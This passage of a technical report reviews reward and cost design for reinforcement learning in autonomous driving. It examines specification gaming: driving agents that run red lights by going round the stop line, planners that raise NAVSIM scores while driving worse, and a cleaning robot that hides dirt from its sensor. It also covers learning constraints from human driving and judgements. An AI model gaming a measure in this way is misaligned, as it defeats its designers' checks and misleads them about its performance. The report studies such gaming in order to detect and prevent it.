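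Even a sensible measure of progress can reward bad driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) consider an objective equal to the share of the route covered. A car that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and declines the rest, though a passenger would much rather have a ride cancelled than be left halfway. Abouelazm and colleagues add that many objectives reward speed or distance in any direction, so an agent can earn reward while driving away from its destination. The minimum completion rate that Roy and colleagues used in their video game would rule out both the parked car and the one that stops halfway.

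### Nineteen studies and eight checks

Knox and colleagues (revised 2022) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. The publications used a single reward instead of thresholds, but many of the faults the review found concern what to measure, which designers must also decide for a cost.

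At least 13 of the 19 gave rewards for heuristics, which are ways of driving that usually go with good outcomes, such as staying near the lane centre, steering straight or not changing lanes. Two more were debatable. Rewarding heuristics can backfire. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Researchers working with one racing game observed that their car took poor lines through the bends because the reward favoured the centre of the track. Rewards of this kind are still common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, lists deviation from the lane centre among the most common reward terms.

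Knox and colleagues then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could calculate totals for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crashing car the higher total. One function, for driving round a roundabout, gives up to 5 points per tenth of a second for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so a fifth of a second at the maximum speed reward offsets the penalty for a crash. The car that crashes halfway scores 601.5, the parked car −50 and a car that completes the drive 1,225.

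An agent with this reward has no reason to crash on purpose, because completing a drive scores more than crashing. The problem is that driving scores more than parking, however often the agent crashes.

The other two rewards rank the parked car above the crash, so there is some crash rate at which driving and parking score equally. Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point. If a share p of drives succeed and the rest crash halfway, it satisfies

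G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward of a drive. Rearranging gives the number of successful drives per crash:

p / (1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(parked)).

A crash drive covers half the route, so the distance per crash is (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × the route length.

The stricter of the two rewards is for driving through crowds on a 40-metre route. A successful drive scores −31.4, staying parked until the 120-second time limit scores −120, and crashing halfway scores about −2,342. A crash therefore scores 2,222 less than staying parked, and a successful drive 88.6 more, so driving and parking score the same on average at 25 successful drives per crash, or one crash every 1.02 kilometres. (Knox and colleagues print −516 for the crash, but the reward formula and their final answer both imply −2,342.) For the other reward, which is for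 crossing junctions, the break-even rate is one crash every 0.11 kilometres.

For comparison, they estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would drive about 2,000 times as far per crash as the stricter reward requires. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. The figures rest on rough assumptions about route lengths and time limits, and one of the nine rewards was designed for a video game. But the gap is so wide that the assumptions hardly matter. For example, halving the time limit for the crowd reward raises the distance per crash only to about 3.2 kilometres.

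A heavy crash penalty can teach an agent early in training to stay parked, and a researcher might defend the low penalties on those grounds. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Combining a Lagrange multiplier with a gradually tightened threshold does much the same thing automatically.

Comparing drives and calculating indifference points are two of the eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. They treat failing any of the first four as a fault and failing any of the last four as a warning. The last column below applies the checks to constrained problems:

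| Check | What to look for | What a threshold changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of its outcome | A loose cap limits the harm, but a cap on lane distance is still a heuristic |
| Preference order | People prefer one drive and the reward prefers the other | A tight crash limit excludes frequent crashing, whatever the progress |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and parking score equally | The designer sets the crash rate directly |
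| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | Nothing |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that no term measures | Nothing |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Separate limits don't add up, but overlaps within one cost still do |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward until the agent behaves | Training sets the weights, but designers can tune thresholds the same way |
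| Incomplete description | Missing details of the problem | Readers also need the costs, thresholds and discounting |

A threshold is most useful for risk tolerance, because it constrains the crash rate directly. It doesn't close loopholes or add missing attributes, so these are the most important things to check for a designer who has already chosen thresholds.

Trial and error is also hard to avoid. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the agent drove acceptably. Designers who loosen a threshold whenever training fails are using trial and error too, and the final threshold then reflects what one algorithm could achieve. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending a drive.

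### Gaming at red lights

Knox and colleagues found no disastrous loopholes in the driving literature, perhaps because researchers had noticed such loopholes and changed the reward before publishing. More recent studies have measured both gaming and omission in driving simulators, but their agents had fixed rewards rather than thresholds.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) report the clearest case of gaming in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained a policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with copies of it driving every moving car. The agents received a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction.

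The researchers tested the policy in CARLA and inspected 110 red-light violations by hand. In about 16% of them, the car ran the red light by moving into the oncoming lane and going around the end of the stop line without touching the line. This is gaming in the strict sense, since the agent avoided the measured event but still did what the penalty was meant to prevent.

In the other 84% of cases, the light changed after the car had crossed the line. This was acceptable in training, but CARLA counts it as a violation if the car isn't fully inside the junction. An overall violation rate would have combined the two causes. An earlier system called Gigaflow ran very few red lights, even though Sisask and colleagues believe its reward was very similar, so an agent doesn't necessarily exploit every loophole.

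The same policy also shows what happens when a requirement is left out. The map didn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers included no penalty at stop or yield lines. Of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, 62% happened when the car had nobody to give way to. In 24% the car gave way but stopped before or after the line, and in 14% it failed to stop and created danger. The researchers then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, so the agents had learned to avoid each other, but they hadn't learned who has priority. The car on the main road gave way in 59% of encounters, and hiding the stop lines changed the outcome of only one.

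### Better scores and worse driving on NAVSIM

The largest body of evidence comes from NAVSIM, because many teams now train on its score directly. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, examined the first version of that score:

score = no at-fault collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12.

NAVSIM also checks whether the car drives in the right direction, but gives this check zero weight in its score. The researchers made 42 matched pairs by shifting normal trajectories sideways into oncoming lanes, keeping the speeds the same. The wrong-way versions travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, and their scores differed from those of the originals by an average of 0.00002.

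These pairs reveal a gap in the score but don't show that trained planners fall into it. For that, Zhu and colleagues compared released planners before and after reinforcement learning:

| Planner | Score | Direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
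| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive, versions 1 and 2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Every planner's score rose, but in the first four rows, lane keeping got worse and heading jitter increased. Heading jitter, measured in radians, adds up how abruptly the planned path changes its rate of turning, so lower is better. Direction compliance fell by small amounts, and Qwen-Drive's fall could be chance, but the smaller ReCogDrive model's shortfall from perfect compliance grew by about two-thirds.

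NoRD improved on every measure in the table. Zhu and colleagues point out that it started from a much lower score and so had more room to improve. It also chooses from a fixed set of trajectories derived from human driving, which may keep it from producing the strangest plans. An agent can therefore get worse at meeting a requirement that the score leaves out, but it won't necessarily. Including the requirement can help, as it did when Girgis and colleagues made direction a separate constraint.

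The score includes comfort only as a set of limits, which plans failed in just 0.14% of cases, so it rarely distinguishes between plans. A stricter check compares successive plans. On a set of difficult scenes, reinforcement learning cut the score on this check from 0.76 to 0.33 for the smaller ReCogDrive model and from 0.81 to 0.34 for Qwen-Drive, while NoRD's rose from 0.60 to 0.65. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which ran ten families of driving models in one shared codebase, also found that reinforcement learning raised the main score and lowered this kind of comfort.

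### Plans that only work with a forgiving controller

NAVSIM scores the motion of a simulated car as a controller follows the plan, rather than the plan itself. The controller smooths out much of the plan's roughness. After reinforcement learning, the smaller ReCogDrive model's planned peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the improvements depended on that smoothing. They ran the planners on 288 difficult scenes, with a new plan every half second. In one condition the usual controller followed the plans, and in the other the car moved exactly as planned. With the controller, reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Drive's average score from 0.70 to 0.83. Without it, the same training lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.40, and the number of times the car left the road rose from 26 to 111. Both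 ReCogDrive models also improved with the controller and got worse without it, while NoRD improved in both conditions.

This is strong evidence because the planners, scenes and scoring rules were the same throughout. Every real car has a controller and a lot of inertia, so moving exactly as planned isn't more realistic, but a real controller won't behave exactly like NAVSIM's either. In constrained training, a jerk cost measured after the controller is therefore a poor measure of how smooth the agent's planned motion was.

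Fu and colleagues found two more weaknesses in the score. The first is that nearly identical plans can get very different scores. Some researchers generate several plans per scene, use the correct answers to choose the best one, and report its score. With six plans, this adds 0.90 to 1.34 points out of 100, more than the 0.83 points that separate the five best earlier methods. In one test, 42% of the gain came from about 1% of scenes, in which the best and worst plans stayed within a metre of each other but their scores differed by at least 50 points.

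The second weakness is that the standard images are clear. When Fu and colleagues halved the brightness, the AutoVLA model's score fell from 89.5 to 80.4. An agent that meets a threshold in good light may therefore miss it at dusk.

Other claims about gaming in driving are warnings rather than observations of what an agent did. *HAD* (2026) warns that training on one aggregated score may lead to gaming, and trains on each metric separately. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that an agent stuck behind an obstacle might drive into it, because the penalties for waiting could add up to more than the penalty for a collision. Both warnings are plausible, and the numbers in Knox and colleagues' review support the second.

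### Why a good proxy can stop working

Among ordinary drivers, frequent braking probably goes with a rough ride. A designer who checked the braking count against recorded human drives might find a strong correlation and conclude that the count was a good proxy for roughness. But training can break the correlation, because it pushes the agent towards driving that no human in the recordings tried.

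*Correlated Proxies* turned this idea into a definition, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) build on it in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. The definition starts with a reference policy, such as an imitation of human driving. The proxy has a correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions this policy produces. Gaming has occurred if training on the proxy yields a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

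Liu and colleagues don't assume that the proxy is right. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with it, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst one. This leads to a guarantee:

true improvement ≥ r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

Here m is how much the new policy improves the proxy over the reference policy, and χ² measures how differently the two policies behave, and is zero if they behave identically. Improvements are in units of the standard deviation under the reference policy.

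Suppose the new policy improves the proxy by 1, with χ² = 2. If r is 0.8, the true reward improves by at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the policy moves further from the reference, to χ² = 5, this lower bound drops to −0.4, so the true reward may have fallen. With r = 0.3 and χ² = 2, the bound is −0.65. The same gain on the proxy is therefore much less reassuring when the agent behaves very differently from the drivers the designer tested the proxy on.

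The guarantee also requires that the new policy never does anything the reference policy never did. If it does, the true reward could be arbitrarily bad despite the correlation. Driving round the end of a stop line is a likely example, because careful human drivers would almost never do it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five problems, including the motorway junction where the agent parks on the slip road. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than those from an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy, and roughly similar true rewards. But the researchers left drives out of the worst-case score when a policy did something the reference policy never did, and reported how common such behaviour was separately. These are the cases where gaming is hardest to rule out. The designer also has to choose r without knowing the true reward. For the junction,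 the researchers tried several values and chose 0.3, a weak correlation.

### When a cap on a cost bounds the loss

A cost can sometimes measure the gap between the proxy and the true goal exactly. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, October 2026) gives a small example. A robot on a five-by-five grid has to take four pieces of dirt to a bin. The proxy is a sensor that counts the squares that look clean. The robot can raise the count by taking dirt to the bin, but also by covering dirt with a rug or picking up a piece and never delivering it.

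The cost is 1 for each piece the robot covers, plus 1 if it is still carrying a piece at the end. Each piece that disappears from the sensor's view has then either reached the bin or added 1 to the cost. In every episode,

gain on the sensor = pieces delivered + cost.

If a hard cap keeps the cost at K or less, the number of pieces delivered is at least the sensor's gain minus K. With a cap of 1 and a gain of 3, the robot must have delivered at least two pieces. The ordinary threshold, on average undiscounted cost, guarantees only that the average number delivered is at least the average gain minus the threshold, so a single episode can be much worse.

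The bound holds only if the cost includes every way of fooling the sensor and counts each for at least as much as it adds to the proxy. This is easy to verify in Osei's grid, where the rules allow only two ways, but harder for red lights. A designer could add a cost for passing through the junction in the oncoming lane, but the agent might then cut across a petrol station forecourt. The bound is also relative to the proxy, so a robot that does nothing satisfies it with zero gain and zero cost, just as a parked car satisfies its thresholds.

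The experiment supports the arithmetic more than the training method. Osei used a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost rather than a cap, and trained on a single layout. The agent without the penalty delivered nothing, while the penalized agent covered no dirt and delivered two pieces. It was still carrying a third at the end, so by the study's own definition it hadn't entirely stopped gaming. The penalized agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

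(The reported totals don't quite match. Both agents finished with 23 clean-looking squares, apparently from the same starting layout, but Osei lists gains of 2 and 3. The first agent may have been carrying a piece that the total missed.)

### Checks that a designer can run

A simple check is to record measures that play no part in training. Waymo's robotaxis illustrate why, although they are an example from deployment, not evidence about constrained training. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. In November, California still barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no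 collisions or injuries resulted. Both findings can be true because a count of injury crashes doesn't include cars driving into a closed road without injuring anyone.

If an agent has a braking threshold, the designer should also measure behavior that the threshold doesn't cover, such as deceleration without the brake, lateral acceleration, steering rate and minor departures from the lane. The designer should compare the new agent with the reference agent on the same roads. If braking falls by a quarter and steering rate doubles, the agent has probably replaced rough braking with rough steering. Because nearly every plan passed NAVSIM's comfort check, Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting continuous values as well as pass rates. They also recommend measuring the planned motion separately from the motion after the controller.

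The designer can also show people pairs of drives, ask which is better and check whether the costs rank them the same way. It's important to include drives by the trained agent. If, to use hypothetical numbers, the costs match people's choices on 90% of pairs of human drives but only 60% of pairs from the agent, training has led the agent to drive in ways that the costs measure poorly. The most informative pairs are those in which the agent passes every threshold but people still strongly prefer the other drive, because they point to what the costs leave out.

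Some driving data already include human ratings. *NoRD* (2026) also trained its model, of the same name, on a Waymo dataset whose score compares each plan with three trajectories that people had rated. People can also mark the moment when a drive goes wrong. In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023), the reward for a motorway simulator omits lane changes. A simulated user marks every five-step stretch with more than two lane changes and identifies the car's sideways position as the problem. Real people would be less consistent, but the designer learns more from a marked moment than from a low rating for the whole drive.

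The most demanding check is to search for bad drives with low costs, and the easiest way to find them is to script them. Before training anything, Osei wrote one robot that hides dirt and one that delivers it, and ran both on 20 random layouts. Their sensor readings were almost identical, at 24.0 and 23.9, although the first delivered nothing and the second delivered 3.6 pieces on average. A similar test for driving could script one car that stays parked, one that coasts abruptly and swerves, and one that drives round stop lines, then calculate their costs. If the swerving car meets every threshold, the thresholds need revising before any agent trains under them.

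An automatic search can find cases that nobody thought to script. The designer keeps every threshold but replaces the objective with something unpleasant, such as the total change in steering angle, and trains an agent to maximise it. If the resulting drive is unacceptable, the thresholds don't rule it out. Searching over plans can also work, without retraining. Zhu and colleagues examined TOAD, a program that searches for the plan with the highest predicted NAVSIM score. When it always took the top candidate, the official score rose and direction compliance fell.

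After changing a cost, the designer has to search again for bad driving that meets every threshold. Zhu and colleagues replaced NAVSIM's pass-or-fail comfort check with three continuous versions, which should have penalised jittery plans more. All three still ranked the second version of DiffusionDrive above the smoother first version, because they measured the motion after the controller had smoothed it.

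## Can costs and thresholds be learned from human driving and human judgements?

People who can't define smooth driving can often drive smoothly, or at least recognise a smooth ride as a passenger. Researchers have therefore tried to find costs and thresholds that would explain recorded driving or people's judgements of it.

### What recorded driving can't settle

Many different constraints can explain the same driving. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, a cost of 1 per hard stop with a threshold of 2 permits the same policies as a cost of 10 with a threshold of 20. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) therefore fixes the threshold in advance and learns only the cost.

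Behaviour that is missing from the recordings is a bigger problem. Suppose that nobody uses the hard shoulder in 1,000 recorded drives. A rule may forbid it, or the drivers may have had nothing to gain from it, and the difference matters when an agent could save time by using it. Gaurav and colleagues resolve this by assuming that they know the drivers' objective. If the drivers wanted to go fast and the shoulder was faster, the fact that they didn't use it suggests a constraint.

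More than one constraint can fit the same demonstrations. The convergence proof by Gaurav and colleagues uses a cost proportional to the reward, scaled so that the demonstrator's total cost equals the threshold. For a driving agent rewarded for progress, this would mean making no more progress than the demonstrator did. If only one policy makes exactly that much progress, as the proof assumes, the constraint reproduces the demonstrator's driving perfectly. But it includes nothing about gaps or braking and would be useless on another road. A close match to recorded driving is therefore weak evidence that a learned cost describes what the drivers were avoiding.

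### A safe set built from many drivers

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) learn constraints from drivers' demonstrations without needing to know what each driver wanted. They assume that the drivers had different objectives, such as turning left or turning right, but shared the same constraints and met all of them. Their method has three steps.

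1. Describe each driver by the discounted totals of some chosen features, such as speed, position and indicators for crashing or leaving the road.
2. Treat each driver's totals as a point, and find the smallest convex shape that contains all the points.
3. Turn each side of that shape into a cost and a threshold, and train a new agent under them with an ordinary constrained algorithm.

Every policy inside the shape is safe if the true costs are weighted sums of the features. Mixing two drivers' policies then mixes their costs in the same proportions, so if both drivers' costs are under a threshold, the mixture's cost is too.

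Here is an invented example with two features and three drivers:

| Driver | Steps with hard braking | Steps with short headway |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6% |
| B | 6% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 1% |

The shape is a triangle. Its side between A and B becomes the constraint that the two percentages add up to at most 8%. An agent may therefore have 4% of each but not 5% of each. Although A and B each have 6% of one, no driver showed that 5% of both together was acceptable.

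The triangle also excludes an agent with no hard braking and no short headways, because no driver avoided both. Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than the triangle is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. But a designer who knows that reducing either behaviour is never unsafe can add that assumption and extend the set down to zero for both.

A more familiar approach, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward that would explain the observed driving. Lindner and colleagues prove that there may be no single penalty that explains the behaviour of several drivers with different objectives. Similarly, in the earlier example, a fine that deterred reckless driving at one fare failed to deter it at a higher fare.

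They tested their method at a simulated four-way intersection. They generated synthetic demonstrations by optimising a driving controller for various objectives under known constraints. With about 200 demonstrations, the new agent earned high returns and rarely broke a constraint. Violations also stayed low in two harder tests. In one, the demonstrators only turned left or right and the agent had to go straight on. In the other, the surrounding drivers were very defensive in the demonstrations and very aggressive in the test.

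Agents trained by inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the objective. Directly copying the demonstrators did best on the original task, but it did much worse at going straight on, which nobody had demonstrated, and it broke constraints among the aggressive drivers.

Part of the new method's safety record comes from a fallback controller that stops before the intersection and stays there, for a return of zero. The program used this controller when training found no policy inside the safe set. Whenever training did find one, that policy was actually safe.

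The guarantee is also much weaker when the designer has to estimate each driver's totals from a sample of drives. With 10 features, three constraints, 200 drivers and a discount factor of 0.9, the designer would need about 47,000 drives from each driver, according to the paper's formula, to be 95% sure that no total cost exceeds its threshold by more than 0.1.

### Changing the assumed threshold

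Gaurav and colleagues learn what they call a soft constraint, which drivers have to meet only on average, like the thresholds discussed throughout this report. Their method alternates between two steps. It first trains an agent to maximise the known reward under the current cost. It then raises the cost of the agent's behaviour as far as possible while keeping the demonstrators' average total cost below the fixed threshold. Behaviour that only the agent shows is therefore assigned a high cost, and the agent gradually starts to drive like the demonstrators.

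Gaurav and colleagues point out that fixing the threshold is harmless only if the learned cost can take any value. Their own network can only output costs between 0 and 1 per step, so the threshold matters. When they raised it from 0.99 to 2.99 and then 5.99 on two small grid games, the method gave high costs to more squares and matched the true cost less well. This is probably because a demonstrator with a threshold of 5.99 can cross five squares that cost 1 each, so the method can give high costs even to squares the demonstrator used. They didn't repeat this test on driving.

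They applied the method to about 100 drives that drones had recorded on German motorways. The learned cost rises when the distance between the centres of the cars falls below 60 to 80 metres at 20 m/s, or 125 to 150 metres at 40 m/s, which is a gap of roughly 3 to 4 seconds. It's encouraging that the required gap grows with speed. But 3 to 4 seconds is about twice the 1.8 seconds at which Selvaraj and colleagues start to class drivers as cautious. Perhaps the recorded drivers kept long gaps only because traffic was light, and the method mistook this for a constraint. The experiment can't rule this out, because nobody knows these drivers' true constraint.

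Imperfect drivers cause a similar problem. Gaurav and colleagues expect that their method would learn constraints that make the drivers' mistakes look optimal. If someone drives slowly because they are distracted, for example, the method might learn a limit on speed.

### Inferring rules from recorded traffic

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, learn a rule about how traffic normally moves. Their model assigns a number φ to each change from one moment to the next, including changes in speed and distance to other vehicles. Training makes φ low for the changes that recorded drivers made, using

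likelihood of a change ∝ exp(−φ).

A planner must then keep φ at or below 0.05 at every step and obey hand-written limits on speed, acceleration and distance to the vehicle in front.

The training data came from inD, a set of drone recordings of urban intersections. Geng and colleagues used 80% of the 384 trajectories in one recording. They tested the result on a second inD recording, on a roundabout from the rounD dataset and on a motorway from highD, without retraining:

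| Violations | Roundabout | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rule | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Speed limit and vehicle dynamics | 3.34% | 3.62% |
| Collision rule | 4.70% | 4.58% |

The collision rule appears to require a distance of at least 10 metres from the vehicle in front, so these figures aren't necessarily crash rates.

The 0.00% in the first row only measures whether the planner obeyed a rule that came from the same system, so it is less impressive than it looks. On the first inD recording, all four methods compared scored 0.00% on the learned rule, so it didn't distinguish between them. Geng and colleagues report that their method had the lowest average violation rate, but the column in their table that seems to be theirs shows 1.81% on that recording, against 1.64% for constrained policy optimisation.

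A rule based on what is common also works poorly in emergencies. Drivers rarely brake as hard as they can, so φ may be high for a full emergency stop even when stopping is the right response.

### Labelling drives as safe or unsafe

Judging a drive is easier than giving a perfect demonstration. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri have an evaluator watch the agent's drives between rounds of training and label each segment as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it, and as safe otherwise. The method learns an indicator cost from these labels, and the designer supplies the threshold.

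The difficulty is working out which moment made a segment unsafe. Chirra and colleagues give every moment the label of its whole segment and train a network to predict the label. With enough data, the estimated probability that a moment is safe is

safe appearances / (safe appearances + unsafe appearances),

and the moment costs 1 if this is below one half. Suppose a car signals and begins to pull out in 50 segments, and in 30 of them it goes on to cut someone up. The estimate for signalling is 20/50, or 40%, so signalling gets a cost of 1 although it did no harm.

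Given enough labels that cover every situation, errors of this kind only overestimate the cost. An agent that meets the threshold on the learned cost then also meets it on the true cost, but it may be far too cautious. Chirra and colleagues loosened the threshold to compensate, which improved performance on one robot task. However, the designer has to guess how much to loosen it, and loosening it too much removes the guarantee.

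To save effort, the evaluator sees only drives that contain enough unfamiliar situations. In one comparison, this method used about 1,950 queries on average and worked better than choosing 2,000 drives at random or by the network's uncertainty.

The driving tests covered changing lanes, getting past a blocked road and overtaking on a two-lane highway. The agents were about as safe as agents trained on the true cost. But the labels came from a script that calculated the true cost, so the tests don't show whether people can judge driving consistently. The script also labelled every time step, because the untrained agent drove so badly that nearly any longer segment would have been unsafe. At ten steps a second, a person would have to give 36,000 labels for an hour of driving.

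### Choosing the better of two drives

People may find it easier to say which of two drives is better. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. If C₁ and C₂ are the total costs of two drives,

probability of preferring drive 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(C₁ − C₂)).

Training adjusts the costs until these probabilities fit the choices. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), Li, Ruan and Geng argue that this tends to underestimate danger, because choices reveal the order of the costs much better than their size. If drive 2 costs 5 more than drive 1, the model already predicts that people will prefer drive 1 more than 99% of the time, so a difference of 50 fits the same choices hardly any better.

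Learned costs can rank drives correctly even if their sizes are wrong, but the sizes must be accurate when the average cost is compared with a threshold. Suppose one drive in ten has a cost of 50 and the rest have a cost of zero, so the true average is 5. If the model learns a cost of 5 for the bad drive, the learned average is 0.5, and the agent meets a threshold of 2 when it should fail.

Li, Ruan and Geng therefore also collect a safe or unsafe label for each drive. They set the threshold at 0 and train the model to give safe drives a total cost below 0 and unsafe drives a total cost above a margin δ, instead of just above 0. They prove that this gives unsafe drives higher costs than training without the margin. The costs may still be wrong, because neither labels nor choices show how much worse a crash is than a near miss. The program adjusts δ during training so that the predicted share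 of unsafe drives matches the labelled share, but this only corrects how many drives the model predicts are unsafe, not how severe it rates them.

In a simulated robot navigation task with a true cost limit of 20, adding the margin reduced the cost from the standard model's 27.0 to 18.5, with almost the same return. The method of Chirra and colleagues was much too cautious in this test, with a cost of 8.2 and about a quarter of the return. Li, Ruan and Geng suspect that labels on segments caused it to overestimate the cost.

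On two simulated highway tasks, a blocked road and a lane change, the new method had average costs of 0.07 and 0.08, below the threshold of 0.1. The standard model exceeded the threshold on both. These results assume feedback without mistakes or contradictions, which real passengers would be unlikely to provide.

Learning from human judgements is attractive because nobody has to name a threshold. People set it implicitly when they call one drive safe and a slightly worse one unsafe. However, the driving experiments with labels and choices are mostly about danger, and they don't show whether this approach would work for smoothness.

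### Turning a risk preference into a threshold

Another option is to write the cost by hand and let the passenger influence the threshold. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car joining a motorway. The program combines the passenger's risk level, from 0 to 100%, with the traffic density to get a threshold between 0 and 0.1.

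The conversion uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to several categories. These are the rules for the cost limit:

| Risk level | High density | Medium density | Low density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Small | Small | Medium |
| Neutral | Small | Medium | Large |
| Aggressive | Medium | Large | Large |

Take a risk level of 45% and a density of 0.57, on a scale from 0.5 to 1. The risk level is partly conservative and partly neutral, and the density is partly low and partly medium, so several rules apply at once. Together they support a small limit with strength 0.25, a medium one with 0.35 and a large one with 0.65. The program combines these into one shape and takes its centre, which gives a limit of 0.0595. (The paper's text says that an aggressive user in low-density traffic gets a small limit. The table says large, which fits the pattern better.)

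The precision of 0.0595 is misleading, because Li, Yuan and colleagues chose the categories and rules themselves. They report no study in which passengers stated a preference and then said whether the ride matched it. It's also hard to see how a passenger would know whether their preference is 45% or 60%. Asking how many hard stops they would accept in an hour would at least give a meaningful number.

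The simulations also give reason to doubt that users benefit from choosing their own limit. Li, Yuan and colleagues trained agents with limits of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. The limit had a large effect on cost but hardly any on reward, and both were best at 0.01. A user who accepts more risk therefore gets a more dangerous merge with almost no benefit. On these results, everyone should have the same strict limit. A choice would matter more for comfort, since some passengers would accept a rougher ride to arrive sooner.

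### Cost functions written by language models

A language model can turn a written requirement directly into code. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) gives the prompt for this. The model receives descriptions of what counts as unsafe and what the agent observes, and must write a Python function that returns 0 for a safe observation and 1 for an unsafe one. The procedure also includes feedback on the function. One example is Push2, a simulated task that doesn't involve driving.

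An engineer can read the code, which is its big advantage over a learned network. For example, if the requirement is a two-second gap and the function divides the distance between the cars by the wrong car's speed, an engineer can find and fix the mistake.

The instruction also asks the model to be "a little more conservative" and to count some near misses as unsafe, which makes the threshold harder to interpret. If the model raises a two-second gap to 2.5 seconds, many more steps have a cost, and a threshold of 5% of steps becomes stricter by an amount nobody chose. The designer should run the finished function on recorded drives before setting the threshold.

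*VLM-SAFE* (2025) argues that keeping a cost under a threshold leaves out much of the driving context. It uses a model that takes in both images and text to infer a safety score for each state. Such a score could account for a child about to chase a ball into the road, which a cost on headway would miss. But there is no formula to inspect, so the designer can check the scores only by comparing them with people's judgements or with what happened next.

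Code that runs without errors can still measure the wrong thing, so the designer should compare its results with people's judgements, as with a hand-written cost. The test clips should include hard braking that was justified and smooth driving that was dangerous. It would also help to have the model write the function several times. If the versions give different results on many clips, the written requirement is probably too vague.

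### Whose driving sets the limit?

Lindner and colleagues assume that every demonstrator is safe, so one unsafe driver is enough to undermine their method. If the triangle example also included a tailgater with a short headway in 12% of steps, the shape would stretch to include that driver. If tailgating were the fastest way to drive, the new agent might then copy it exactly.

The method of Gaurav and colleagues averages over drivers, which reduces the influence of bad ones. If 90 drivers never tailgate and 10 do so in 20% of steps, the average is 2%, and the learned constraint will allow about that much tailgating.

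Neither approach helps with faults that nearly everyone shares. If most recorded drivers slightly exceed the speed limit, the learned constraint will probably permit it. The obvious remedy is to keep hand-written costs for anything the law states as a number and learn only the rest, much as Geng and colleagues do with their fixed speed limit. A designer can also select the demonstrators, perhaps by the legal standard of a careful and competent driver, but this requires some definition of good driving, which the designer was hoping to avoid.

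Human judgements have an advantage over driving data because people can object to things that most drivers do. For example, someone who follows other cars closely when driving may dislike it as a passenger. But judgements of safety vary from person to person, as Chirra and colleagues acknowledge, so the designer still has to decide whose to use and what to do when they conflict.

### Do learned costs work on new roads?

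The intersection experiment is the best evidence that learned constraints can transfer to a new driving task, although its demonstrations were synthetic. Chirra and colleagues also found that a learned cost can transfer to a different robot. They learned costs with a simple simulated robot, leaving out measurements of the robot itself, such as its acceleration, and then used those costs to train a four-legged robot. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 40, the four-legged robot had an average cost of 37 when trained with the learned cost and 41 with the true one. Its return was about 17% lower with the learned cost, which is within the variation between runs.

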